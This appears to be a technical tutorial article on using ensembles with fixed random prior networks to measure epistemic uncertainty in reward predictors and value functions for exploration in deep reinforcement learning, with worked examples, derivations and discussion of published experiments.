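# Random prior networks and ensembles of reward predictors as measures of uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning

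## Reward prediction, replayed data and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent makes its estimates with neural networks. A neural network outputs a number for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the number alone does not show whether the network was trained on similar inputs. A common remedy is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. A random prior network is a second network, with random weights that never change, added to each member of the ensemble. The member's prediction is the sum of the two outputs. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed this method in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement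 Learning* because an ordinary ensemble's only source of uncertainty is the observed data. Agents use the resulting measure of uncertainty either to seek out what they have no data on or to avoid it.

### A robot and a charging dock

In a simple example, a robot moves around a floor of ten by ten cells with a charging dock in one corner. Its state $s$ is the cell it stands in, and its action $a$ is a move up, down, left or right. After each move the environment returns a reward $r$, which is 1 if the robot enters the dock and 0 otherwise. Entering the dock ends the episode. A transition $(s, a, r, s')$ records one move, where $s'$ is the next cell. A policy $\pi$ is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

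What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, as Murphy calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

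A reward as rare as this one is called sparse. A robot that starts in the corner opposite the dock and moves at random will collect a long run of zeros, none of which indicates where the dock is. Osband and colleagues argue that unless something besides observed reward drives the agent in such a task, the agent may need exponentially large amounts of data even for simple problems.

### Learning the reward from stored transitions

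A reward predictor is a network $\hat r_\theta(s,a)$ with weights $\theta$ that estimates the immediate reward of an action in a state. The training algorithm takes a batch $B$ of transitions and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a,r)\in B}\big(\hat r_\theta(s,a) - r\big)^2$$

If the batch contains several different rewards for the same state and action, the prediction that minimises the squared error is their average. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 1 pull the prediction towards two thirds. For a small grid, where a table can hold one entry per state and action, *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) defines the estimated reward as the mean of the rewards observed for that state and action. A network matches these means less exactly, because changing its weights to improve one prediction also changes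 others. This is useful because an agent can't visit every state of a large problem, but it also makes predictions for unvisited states and actions hard to trust.

(The term "reward model" usually has a narrower meaning: a predictor that engineers fit to human judgements or preferences, in settings where no environment pays out a number.)

The transitions come from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (2023) describes the usual design as a fixed-size, first-in-first-out queue from which the algorithm draws each small batch uniformly at random. According to Murphy, this design lets the agent use each transition many times and avoids batches of consecutive transitions, which are too similar for stable training.

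Suppose the agent draws one batch of 32 transitions after each move, from a buffer that holds $N$. A transition stays in the buffer for $N$ moves and appears in each batch $32/N$ times on average, so the network trains on it about 32 times, whatever the size of the buffer. If the dock gave a reward once, replaying that transition makes the network fit the reward more closely but adds no evidence about what the dock will do next time.

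Ensembles learn from the same replay buffer. *CIG* (2026), a recent exploration method, trains each member on replayed transitions with its own mean-squared error loss. It also prevents the agent's training from updating the members' weights, so the agent cannot increase its exploration reward by altering the predictors.

### Why a value function is harder to learn

The reward predictor has a target, $r$, that the environment supplied. A value function has no such luxury, because nobody observes the whole discounted future after a single move. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, builds a target out of the observed reward and the current estimate for the next state:

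$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The algorithm trains the estimate $Q$ towards a target computed partly from $Q$ itself. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this bootstrapping. Statisticians use the same word for resampling a dataset, and it also has that meaning in some work on ensembles. When $\gamma = 0$, the second term of the target vanishes, leaving only reward prediction.

Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with $\gamma = 0.9$, in which only the step out of the last cell has a nonzero reward, equal to 1. All estimates start at 0. The first episode raises the estimate for that last step to 1, the second raises the middle cell's to 0.9, and the third raises the first cell's to 0.81. The effect of the reward moves back one cell per episode, and the targets for earlier cells are wrong until it reaches them. A table of rewards for the same corridor is correct as soon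 as the robot has made each move once.

With neural networks, the circularity can cause a worse problem than delay, because errors in the estimates can compound and make the estimates grow without limit. Practitioners therefore often compute the target from an older, frozen copy of the network. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, call value estimation "fundamentally harder than regression" because of this circularity.

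Oren and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a state's value has to reflect both uncertainty about the targets and whether the network ever trained on that state. Osband and colleagues give a two-state case in which a standard approach gets this wrong. State $s_1$ always leads to $s_2$ and gives no reward, so any uncertainty about the value of $s_2$ is also uncertainty about the value of $s_1$. Yet if the algorithm models the two values as independent random quantities and fits the first to the second by squared error, the best fit has zero uncertainty at $s_1$.

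Predicting only the immediate reward avoids these problems, but uncertainty about reward is local. When a robot is two cells from an unexplored room, the predictor may be certain about the reward for the next move even though the room is unexplored. A separate component, normally a value function that treats the uncertainty as extra reward, has to propagate uncertainty about the room back to the robot's current position.

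### What more data can and cannot settle

So far, "uncertainty" has covered two different things. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. Someone who has never flipped a particular coin does not know its bias, the probability $p$ of heads, but can reduce that uncertainty by flipping it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. Even someone who knows that $p$ is exactly one half cannot predict the next flip, and more flips will not help.

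If every value of $p$ is equally likely at first and half of the flips come up heads, Bayes' rule gives a belief about $p$ with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{4(2n+3)}$ after $2n$ flips. The next flip, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has a standard deviation of 0.5 for every $n$.

| Flips so far | Standard deviation of the belief about $p$ | Standard deviation of the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.5 |
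| 10 | 0.139 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.076 | 0.5 |
| 160 | 0.039 | 0.5 |
| 640 | 0.020 | 0.5 |

Four times the data roughly halves the values in the epistemic column, while the other column does not change. Osband and colleagues use the same example to clear up a confusion over the term "distributional" reinforcement learning, which means training a network to output the whole distribution of returns. As data accumulate for a fair coin, that distribution settles on 0 and 1 with equal weight, while the belief about the coin's bias narrows to a point at one half. They argue that the belief is what matters for exploration.

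Suppose the robot's dock has a loose connector and gives a reward of 1 on half of all visits. An agent that seeks any kind of unpredictability would return to the dock forever, while one that seeks epistemic uncertainty would move on to explore elsewhere after enough visits. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a noisy sensor and add that a very random region may also be dangerous.

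Whether uncertainty can be reduced by learning depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the connector works perfectly but has power only when the ceiling lights are on, and the state records only the robot's cell. The rewards then vary in a way that no reward predictor can explain from the state. If the state also includes the lights, a predictor can learn the variation. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, make this point about robots that push blocks. A predictor can work out the friction of a floor only if its input shows motion across several camera frames, and it cannot predict an unobserved shove. Any quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs acts as irreducible noise for that model, even if a model with better inputs could learn it.

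### Measuring disagreement

Take $K$ reward predictors, each with its own starting weights, and train them separately on the robot's transitions. For one state and action they give $K$ predictions $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_K$. The ensemble's estimate is their mean, and the disagreement is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat r_k(s,a), \qquad \sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat r_k(s,a) - \bar r(s,a)\big)^2}$$

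Here are five invented predictions for a move the robot has made hundreds of times, and five for a move in a part of the floor it has never visited.

| | Five predictions | Mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cell | 0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.00, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Unfamiliar cell | 0.40, −0.30, 0.10, 0.70, −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

For the familiar cell, the deviations from the mean are 0.01, −0.02, 0, −0.01 and 0.02. Their squares average 0.0002, so the standard deviation is 0.014. For the unfamiliar cell, the squares average 0.172, so the standard deviation is 0.41, about 29 times as large. The two cells' means differ by only 0.09. A single network would have given only one number from the lower row, perhaps 0.70, and its output would not have shown that another starting point would have produced −0.40.

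Many papers use the variance instead of the standard deviation. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, Pasero and colleagues, 2025) adds the variance of the predicted rewards to their mean and averages the sum over imagined future steps. The ensemble members in this system are whole models of the environment, and one shared predictor estimates a reward from each. For the numbers above, the variances are 0.0002 and 0.172, a ratio of 860, while the ratio of the standard deviations is 29. The choice therefore has a large effect on how strongly an agent prefers the unfamiliar.

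Disagreement between ensemble members measures only epistemic uncertainty. Each member predicts one number, and the correct prediction for the dock with the loose connector is 0.5. Five well-trained members all predict about 0.5, so their disagreement is close to zero even though the next payment is a coin flip. To capture aleatoric uncertainty as well, the members must output distributions. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a way to split the total variance of such an ensemble into the two kinds, which it credits to Clements and colleagues. The aleatoric part is the variance of the distribution that results from averaging the members. The epistemic part is the variance between members at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. After many visits to the dock with the loose connector, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric.

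### What a good signal has to do

Disagreement between predictors can guide an agent only if it is large where data are missing and shrinks at the right rate as data arrive. Charpentier and colleagues set similar requirements for uncertainty in reinforcement learning. Among other things, they require that epistemic uncertainty fall as an agent trains longer in one environment and be higher in very different environments. They judge that ordinary ensembles guarantee neither.

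Some evidence suggests that ensembles can do the first job. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show a one-dimensional example in which the standard deviation of a set of value estimates is zero at states in the training data and clearly above zero elsewhere. But sparse rewards can cause a problem. Osband and colleagues warn that if an agent has seen only zero rewards, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere. The robot's five networks would then agree about the unvisited corner, where the dock is. Prior networks are designed to prevent this. Oren and colleagues instead give each transition the agent has never observed the largest variance a bounded reward can have. For rewards between −1 and 1, that means a standard deviation of 1, well above the 0.41 in the example.

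Measured uncertainty can shrink too quickly or too slowly. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) predicts that disagreement in a region will fall as data from it arrive, provided the networks have enough capacity. Some other measures of uncertainty lack that tendency. Dropout, for instance, switches off random units in a single network and measures uncertainty by the spread of the outputs. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole dataset does not change this spread, so dropout can give an agent the same uncertainty after ten coin flips as after ten thousand with the same proportion of heads.

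Ensembles trained on replayed data tend to make the opposite error and understate uncertainty. Suppose the robot reaches the dock once, receives a reward of 1, and the algorithm replays that transition until all five members predict 1. If the dock always gives the same reward, their agreement is correct, because one visit is enough to learn it. If the dock might have a loose connector, they agree too soon, because the coin calculation still gives a standard deviation of 0.24 after a single head. Five networks trained on identical targets will agree in both cases, so Osband and colleagues train each member on its own randomly perturbed copy of the data.

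## How a fixed random network keeps the predictors apart

Networks that start from different random weights can still agree on inputs they never trained on. Osband and colleagues show this with a small regression on eleven points, whose inputs are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The target is 0 for the first ten points and 5 for the last. Each network has two hidden layers of 20 rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones.

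An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights fits all eleven points exactly, and its members barely disagree anywhere, even far outside the range of the data. Resampling the data increases disagreement only to the right of the data. If each member trains on eleven random draws from the eleven points, with repeats allowed, it misses the last point, whose value is 5, with probability $(10/11)^{11} \approx 0.35$. About a third of the members therefore stay near 0 to the right of the data, while the predictions of the others rise steeply, so disagreement there is wide. To the left, every resample contains only zeros, so all the members predict 0 however far the input is from the data.

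Before the robot finds the dock, resampling can't help its reward predictors either, because every reward in the replay buffer is zero and any resample will contain only zero rewards too.

A reviewer of the paper by Osband and colleagues suspected that the effect would persist if the targets on the left were all 1 instead of 0. A network of rectified linear units computes a piecewise linear function, which continues along a straight line beyond the last data point. If the nearby targets are all equal, that line is roughly flat for every member of the ensemble. If this is right, a robot that receives a reward of −0.01 for every move has the same problem, because its predictors would all predict −0.01 in rooms it has never entered. The reviewer still thought the example relevant, since agents in sparse-reward tasks see many zeros.

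### Where a plain ensemble gets its disagreement

Suppose a linear predictor has two weights, one for the east half of the floor and one for the west half, and the robot has only been in the east, where it found no reward. An ensemble member starts with weights 0.3 and −0.5. Training on eastern cells moves the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the member still predicts −0.5 for the west. The members' disagreement about the west therefore equals the spread of their starting weights for that half.

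Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the general formula. Take a linear model with more weights than data points, draw each starting weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$, and train by gradient descent until the model fits the data exactly. The variance of the members' predictions at an input $x$ is then

$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

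where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions the data never touched. For an input like the training data this part is zero, and for a very different input it is large, so the ensemble does disagree in the right places. The amount, however, depends on $\alpha$, a setting that engineers normally choose to make training work. If plausible values of the true weights have standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 data points, and it matched to a median error of 1.9%.

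Even this leftover disagreement disappears if the training loss has a single best solution. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that in linear regression with such a loss, every member of a plain ensemble learns identical weights. A small penalty on the size of the weights is enough to give the loss a single best solution, because it determines any weight the data leave open. In the robot's case, it would pull the western weight to 0 in every member.

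Very wide neural networks are nearly linear in their weights during training. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses this to compare a plain ensemble of wide networks with a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of functions that remain plausible given the data. The two do not match because training changes the weights in all layers, while the variance of the random function each network computes before training reflects only the last layer. A random, untrainable function added to each member supplies the missing variance from the earlier layers. If the networks are wide enough, the members are then samples from an exact posterior. The variance of this ensemble is never smaller than that of the plain one.

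### The algorithm of 2018

Osband and colleagues had already added a random, untrainable function to each member two years earlier, and in a simpler form. Their Algorithm 1 takes a dataset, a loss function, a network architecture, a number of members $K$ and a distribution from which to draw prior functions. For each member $k$, it does the following:

1. Draw starting weights $\theta_k$ for the trainable network $f$, using a standard recipe that scales random weights to the size of each layer.
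2. Make the member's own version of the dataset, by adding random noise to the targets or by resampling the data points.
3. Draw a prior network $p_k$ and freeze it.
4. Train $\theta_k$ by gradient descent so that the sum of the two networks fits the member's dataset.

In the experiments the authors multiply the output of $p_k$ by a number $\beta$, the prior scale. A member of an ensemble of reward predictors then has the form

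$$\hat r_k(s,a) = f_{\theta_k}(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

and its squared error on one transition with reward $r$ is

$$\big(f_{\theta_k}(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a) - r\big)^2 = \big(f_{\theta_k}(s,a) - [\,r - \beta\, p_k(s,a)\,]\big)^2$$

The right-hand side is the trainable network's target, the reward minus the prior's output. The network therefore learns to cancel the prior and add the reward on the training data, but nothing trains it to do so elsewhere.

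Here are invented values for five ensemble members with $\beta = 1$, at a cell the robot has visited hundreds of times without reward and at the corner it has never reached.

| Member | Prior, familiar cell | Trainable | Sum | Prior, unvisited corner | Trainable | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.39 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
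| 3 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.36 | −0.01 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.70 |

The disagreement is 0.009 at the familiar cell and 0.47 at the corner, although the robot has never received any reward. Members 2 and 3 predict a positive reward in the corner, which no member of a plain ensemble trained on zeros would do.

The trainable columns for the corner are not zero, because a network that has learned to output −0.39 in one place will output something related nearby. A cell next to the familiar one has a similar prior output, and the trainable network will cancel most of it. Disagreement therefore grows gradually with distance from the data, at a rate that depends on how predictable the prior is. According to Diaz-Bone and colleagues, the spread that remains away from the data depends on how far the observations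 determine the prior's values elsewhere. If the trainable network could reproduce the whole prior function from its values on the visited cells, it would cancel the prior everywhere and the ensemble would collapse. The choice of random function therefore matters, and the next section discusses it.

The prior $p_k$ must stay frozen. If gradient descent could also change it, the sum would just be one larger network with a different random start, and the prior would no longer contribute fixed values. If a new prior were drawn at every training step, the trainable network would have to cancel a function that keeps changing, and the sum would never settle on the observed rewards. The reviewer of the 2018 paper was at first surprised that the prior stays fixed, since other exploration methods redraw their random perturbations every episode, but concluded that the theory requires it. Each prior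 function corresponds to one sample from the posterior, so a member has to keep its prior to remain that sample.

In the linear model with separate weights for east and west, adding a prior whose weights have standard deviation $\beta$ changes the variance from $\alpha^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$ to $(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$. Increasing $\alpha$ would have the same effect in this model, but in a deep network, starting weights that are too large can also make training slow or unstable. A prior network lets an engineer set the spread of the ensemble with $\beta$ and leave $\alpha$ at whatever value trains best. Young's objection still applies in a weaker form, because someone also has to choose $\beta$, and the disagreement is the right size only if $\beta$ suits the problem.

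The method also requires a trainable network that can cancel the prior where there are data. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) reports that, in a regression with sufficiently powerful networks, the ensemble predicted the target accurately and its variance was large outside the training distribution. A network too small to fit both the reward and the negative of the prior leaves an error on the data, and the errors differ between members because their priors differ. The members then disagree even about cells the robot has visited a thousand times, and an agent that seeks disagreement would keep returning to those cells.

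If all the rewards are zero, the trainable network is trained only to predict $-\beta p_k$, and the sum $\hat r_k$ is its prediction error. Disagreement is then the spread of $K$ such errors. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) gives a related result for value functions that take a task or policy as an extra input. It measures uncertainty as the squared error between a trained network and a fixed random one, and proves that in the limit of infinitely wide networks this equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions.

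### Why the recipe samples from a posterior

The theory behind Algorithm 1 is a result about linear regression, which Osband and colleagues present as their Lemma 3. Suppose a target is $y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \epsilon_i$, where the noise $\epsilon_i$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose that before seeing data we believe each weight in $\theta$ is normal with variance $\lambda$ around some mean $\bar\theta$. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior for $\theta$. Writing $X$ for the matrix of inputs and $A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda}I$, its mean and covariance are

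$$A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\bar\theta\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad A^{-1}$$

The lemma replaces this formula with a procedure. Add fresh normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every target to get $\tilde y_i$, and draw random weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior belief. Then solve one of two optimisation problems. In the first, which I will call weight anchoring, the model fits the noisy targets while a penalty pulls its weights towards $\tilde\theta$:

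$$\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\theta\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta - \tilde\theta\rVert^2$$

The additive form keeps $\tilde\theta$ as a fixed function, trains a second model on top of it, and pulls the weights of the second model towards zero:

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta + \theta)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

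Either solution is an exact random sample from the posterior. Repeating the procedure $K$ times with new noise and new $\tilde\theta$ gives $K$ independent samples, and their spread estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

The paper's proof is a single line, and the reviewer asked for a fuller one, which is short enough to give. Setting the derivative of the anchored loss to zero gives the solution

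$$A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top\tilde y + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\tilde\theta\Big)$$

This is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal. Its mean is the posterior mean, because $\tilde y$ averages to $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ averages to $\bar\theta$. Its covariance is $A^{-1}\big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda}I\big)A^{-1}$, which equals $A^{-1}$ because the term in brackets is $A$. The first term in the brackets comes from the noise on the targets and the second from the random weights, so leaving out the noise makes the spread too small. Substituting $\theta + \tilde\theta$ for $\theta$ gives the additive form.

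Suppose the only unknown is the average reward $\theta$ of the dock. The prior belief has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise in the reward has standard deviation 0.5, and the robot has visited once and received 1. Then $A = 1/0.25 + 1 = 5$, so the posterior has mean 0.8 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1/5} \approx 0.45$. If one member draws $\tilde\theta = -0.6$ and a noisy target of 1.2, weight anchoring gives $(4 \times 1.2 - 0.6)/5 = 0.84$. In the additive form, the trainable part has to fit $1.2 - (-0.6) = 1.8$, the penalty shrinks this to 1.44, and adding the prior back gives the same 0.84. Another member with $\tilde\theta = 1.1$ and a noisy target of 0.7 arrives at 0.78. If a second dock had its own independent weight and the robot had never visited it, each member would predict its own random draw, and the members' standard deviation would be 1, matching the prior belief.

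The guarantee does not hold for neural networks. Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a "sanity check" that their method passes and several popular alternatives fail. Algorithm 1 also has no explicit penalty on the trainable weights, so in practice any restraint on how much the trainable network changes far from the data comes from gradient descent and the small starting weights. Bobby He and colleagues show that the 2018 method does not give an exact posterior even for infinitely wide networks, because it leaves out variance from the earlier layers. In their one-dimensional test, with 20 data points in two clusters, an ensemble with anchored weights was overconfident away from the data, and only the ensemble that included the missing variance matched the exact posterior.

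### Anchored weights or an added function

The two forms give identical predictions in a linear model but not in a neural network, where adding two sets of weights is not the same as adding the outputs of two networks. Osband and colleagues found that the additive form did much better in deep reinforcement learning and offer two explanations.

One argument is that a network has many weights but few outputs, and the prior belief that matters concerns the outputs. In the largest of the chain tasks described below, the state is a grid of 3,600 numbers, so a first layer of 20 units has 72,000 weights, while the network outputs only two values. A pull on each weight may have little effect on those two values, whereas an added function changes them directly.

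When weights are anchored to their starting point, the starting weights also serve as the sample from the prior, in addition to determining how well gradient descent works. A distribution that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. With a separate prior network, the starting weights only need to be chosen to make gradient descent work well.

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, make the case for weight anchoring. In their method, anchored ensembling, each member $j$ draws a set of anchor weights once and minimises

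$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - \hat y_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\lVert \Gamma^{1/2}(\theta_j - \theta_{\text{anc},j})\rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each weight, the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. The method adds no noise to the targets. Pearce and colleagues prove, under the assumption that everything is normally distributed, that the resulting ensemble has the right mean but generally too little variance. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct this exactly, but computing that distribution requires knowing how strongly the data constrain every combination of weights, which is infeasible for a neural network.

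They also find two situations in which the simple version is exact. The one that matters here involves weights that don't affect the fit to the data but do affect predictions elsewhere, such as the outgoing weight of a unit that is inactive for every training input and active outside their range. For these weights, the anchored ensemble has exactly the right variance. The other involves perfectly correlated weights, where a change in one can fully compensate for a change in another. So the method understates uncertainty close to the data and should do best far from it, where an exploring agent most needs good estimates.

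Their experiments compared anchoring with an ordinary penalty, which pulls every member's weights towards zero, and with no penalty at all. Ensembles with the ordinary penalty lost their diversity because it drew all the networks to the same solution. Ensembles with no penalty kept some diversity but overfitted. The table gives the share of predictions made with at least 90% confidence by ensembles of five networks, trained to classify pictures of clothing, when the input was something else. Lower is better, since none of these inputs belongs to any class the networks were trained on.

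| Input | No penalty | Penalty towards zero | Penalty towards anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR) | 0.301 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Random noise | 0.045 | 0.143 | 0.006 |

Pearce and colleagues found that anchored networks worked better when they did not start at their anchors. This agrees with the argument about the two roles of starting weights. It also complicates the evidence for the additive form, because the anchored variant in the 2018 chain experiments pulled each network towards its own starting weights. Some of that variant's poor performance may come from using the same weights for both purposes, rather than from anchoring itself. Osband and colleagues did not test anchors that were separate from the starting weights.

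### The experiments behind the method

In their 2018 experiments on value functions, Osband and colleagues used bootstrapped DQN, which trains an ensemble of $K$ value networks in parallel, and added a prior network to each member. Each transition has a 50% chance of entering each member's training data. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random, and until the episode ends it takes the actions with the highest values under that member. This approximates Thompson sampling, in which the probability of choosing an action equals the probability that it is the best one.

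The main test uses an $N$ by $N$ grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Moving right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, except in the far right column, where it gives a reward of 1. The button that means "right" is chosen at random for each cell, so the agent can't solve the task by repeating one button. Only moving right at every step reaches the reward of 1, for a total of about 0.99. Every other policy gets zero or less. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes, and $2^{19}$ exceeds the 500,000 episodes that each agent had.

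The experiments used grid sizes $N$ from 5 to 60, ensembles of 20 members and five random seeds. The task counted as learned once the average shortfall from the best possible return fell below 0.9 per episode. All the ensembles beat a single network that took occasional random actions, but only the ensemble with additive priors kept solving the task as the grid grew. Its learning time increased roughly as $N^3$, so doubling the grid size multiplied the time by about eight. With random exploration, going from 30 to 60 multiplies the time by about a billion. The ensemble with no prior failed to scale, as did the ensemble with anchored weights, where changing the strength of the penalty made little difference. Dropout and NoisyNet, which learns how much random noise to add to its own weights, also failed after tuning.

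Whenever the agent could reach a new cell, the method needs only that at least one member give that cell a high enough value to outweigh the penalty for getting there. When the agent picks that member, it goes to the cell, even if the cell is many steps away. Training on the new data then corrects that member's estimate, and the agent moves on to whatever another member overvalues. No prior network has to encode the policy of always moving right, and probably none does.

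Cartpole swing-up is a harder test in one respect, because its states are continuous and the agent has to generalise between them. A pole hangs from a cart, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and close to the centre of the track. Moving the cart reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that has seen no positive reward quickly learns to keep it still. Only the ensemble with prior networks learned to swing the pole up. The ensemble without them, the single network and D4PG, at the time a leading algorithm for continuous control, never obtained any positive reward. A second reviewer noticed that the successful agent did worse than the others early in training, as one would expect of an agent that keeps moving the cart despite the penalty before it has found any reward.

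The last experiment used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can pass between rewards and the input is raw pixels. To save computation, the ensemble members shared the layers that process the image. In results averaged over three seeds, the prior networks markedly changed the agent's behaviour, and a video on Osband and colleagues' companion website shows a trained agent scoring 3,000. This result is weaker evidence than the other two. The reviewer of the 2018 paper pointed out that Osband and colleagues seemed to have tuned the ensemble with priors but not the one without, and that two earlier exploration methods had already scored about 3,000 and 3,500. The result supports the claim that prior networks help this kind of ensemble, but not that such an ensemble explores better than other methods.

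### What carries over to reward predictors

Algorithm 1 carries over to reward predictors unchanged, because it is a method for supervised learning. Osband and colleagues mention that it could also apply to models of the environment. The failure it fixes carries over too, because the eleven-point regression has fixed targets and no discounted future, so it resembles training a reward predictor more closely than training a value function.

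Lemma 3 even fits reward prediction better. It assumes that the targets are observations with independent noise, and an observed reward can meet this condition. A value target cannot, because it contains the network's own estimate for the next state. The prior then appears in the loss twice. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that training a value function with an added prior $g$ amounts to training the trainable part alone on an altered reward:

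$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

The difference between the two prior terms is unrelated to the task and acts as noise, which the value function propagates backwards from state to state. In a test on cartpole, learning the reward and this difference separately gave more accurate values and better uncertainty estimates. A reward predictor has $\gamma = 0$, so its target is $r - g(s,a)$, the ordinary target of Algorithm 1, and this noise does not arise.

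Bandits, tasks in which each action earns an immediate reward and has no later consequences, also provide direct evidence. Lu and Van Roy's *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) used weight anchoring and noisy targets for neural networks that predict immediate outcomes, a year before the work on value functions. It suggests choosing the prior variance so that the random networks cover the range of plausible outcomes. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (2020) uses the additive form on a bandit whose rewards come from a small neural network, and its prior network has the same architecture as that network. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble on a four-action bandit whose rewards were noisier for some actions than for others. Adding priors to a plain ensemble greatly reduced the reward it lost, and perturbing the data as well reduced the loss further. These were idealised linear ensembles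 with infinitely many members, so the result shows that the recipe helps but not how well five neural networks carry it out.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also found that the benefit of priors is easy to miss. On classification problems, ensembles with and without priors predicted single outcomes about equally well, and the difference appeared when the researchers scored predictions of several outcomes together. Only predictions about more than one outcome distinguish missing knowledge from chance, as the coin from the previous section shows. Someone who knows that the coin is fair and someone who has no idea of its bias both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next flip. For two heads in a row, the first person gives 1/4 and the second 1/3, because the second person takes a head on the first flip as evidence that the coin favours heads. Priors did not always help, and they hardly improved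 an ensemble of ten networks when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels in half of the classes of an image dataset.

The results on the chain carry over less easily to ensembles of reward predictors. Each member of the 2018 ensemble is a value function, so a high estimate for an unvisited cell spreads back through the member's own targets to the states that lead there. The reviewer doubted this would work until the authors explained that each member trains only on its own estimates. The agent also follows one member for a whole episode, which lets it get through a long series of penalized moves. An ensemble of reward predictors has neither feature and relies on a separate value function to carry its disagreement back to earlier states.

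The 2018 paper also tested a single value network with a bonus for rarely visited states, equal to $\beta/\sqrt{N_t(s)}$, where $N_t(s)$ is the true number of visits to the state and $\beta$ here scales the bonus. Even with exact counts, this agent learned the chain much more slowly than the ensemble with priors at every setting tested. The paper suggests that such bonuses may carry uncertainty across many steps inefficiently. An agent that adds its reward predictors' disagreement to the reward works in the same way, so even a perfect measure of local uncertainty would not guarantee the cubic learning time.

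## Which random function to use as the prior

Algorithm 1 accepts any frozen random function as a prior, but the choice determines how quickly the ensemble members' disagreement grows as inputs move away from the data. Suppose a prior's output is linear along one row of the robot's floor, and the robot has visited two cells in that row. A trainable network that cancels the prior in those two cells and is also linear along the row will cancel it in the unvisited cells too. If the prior instead rises and falls every few cells, its values in two cells do not determine the rest of the row, and the ensemble members continue to disagree in the unvisited cells.

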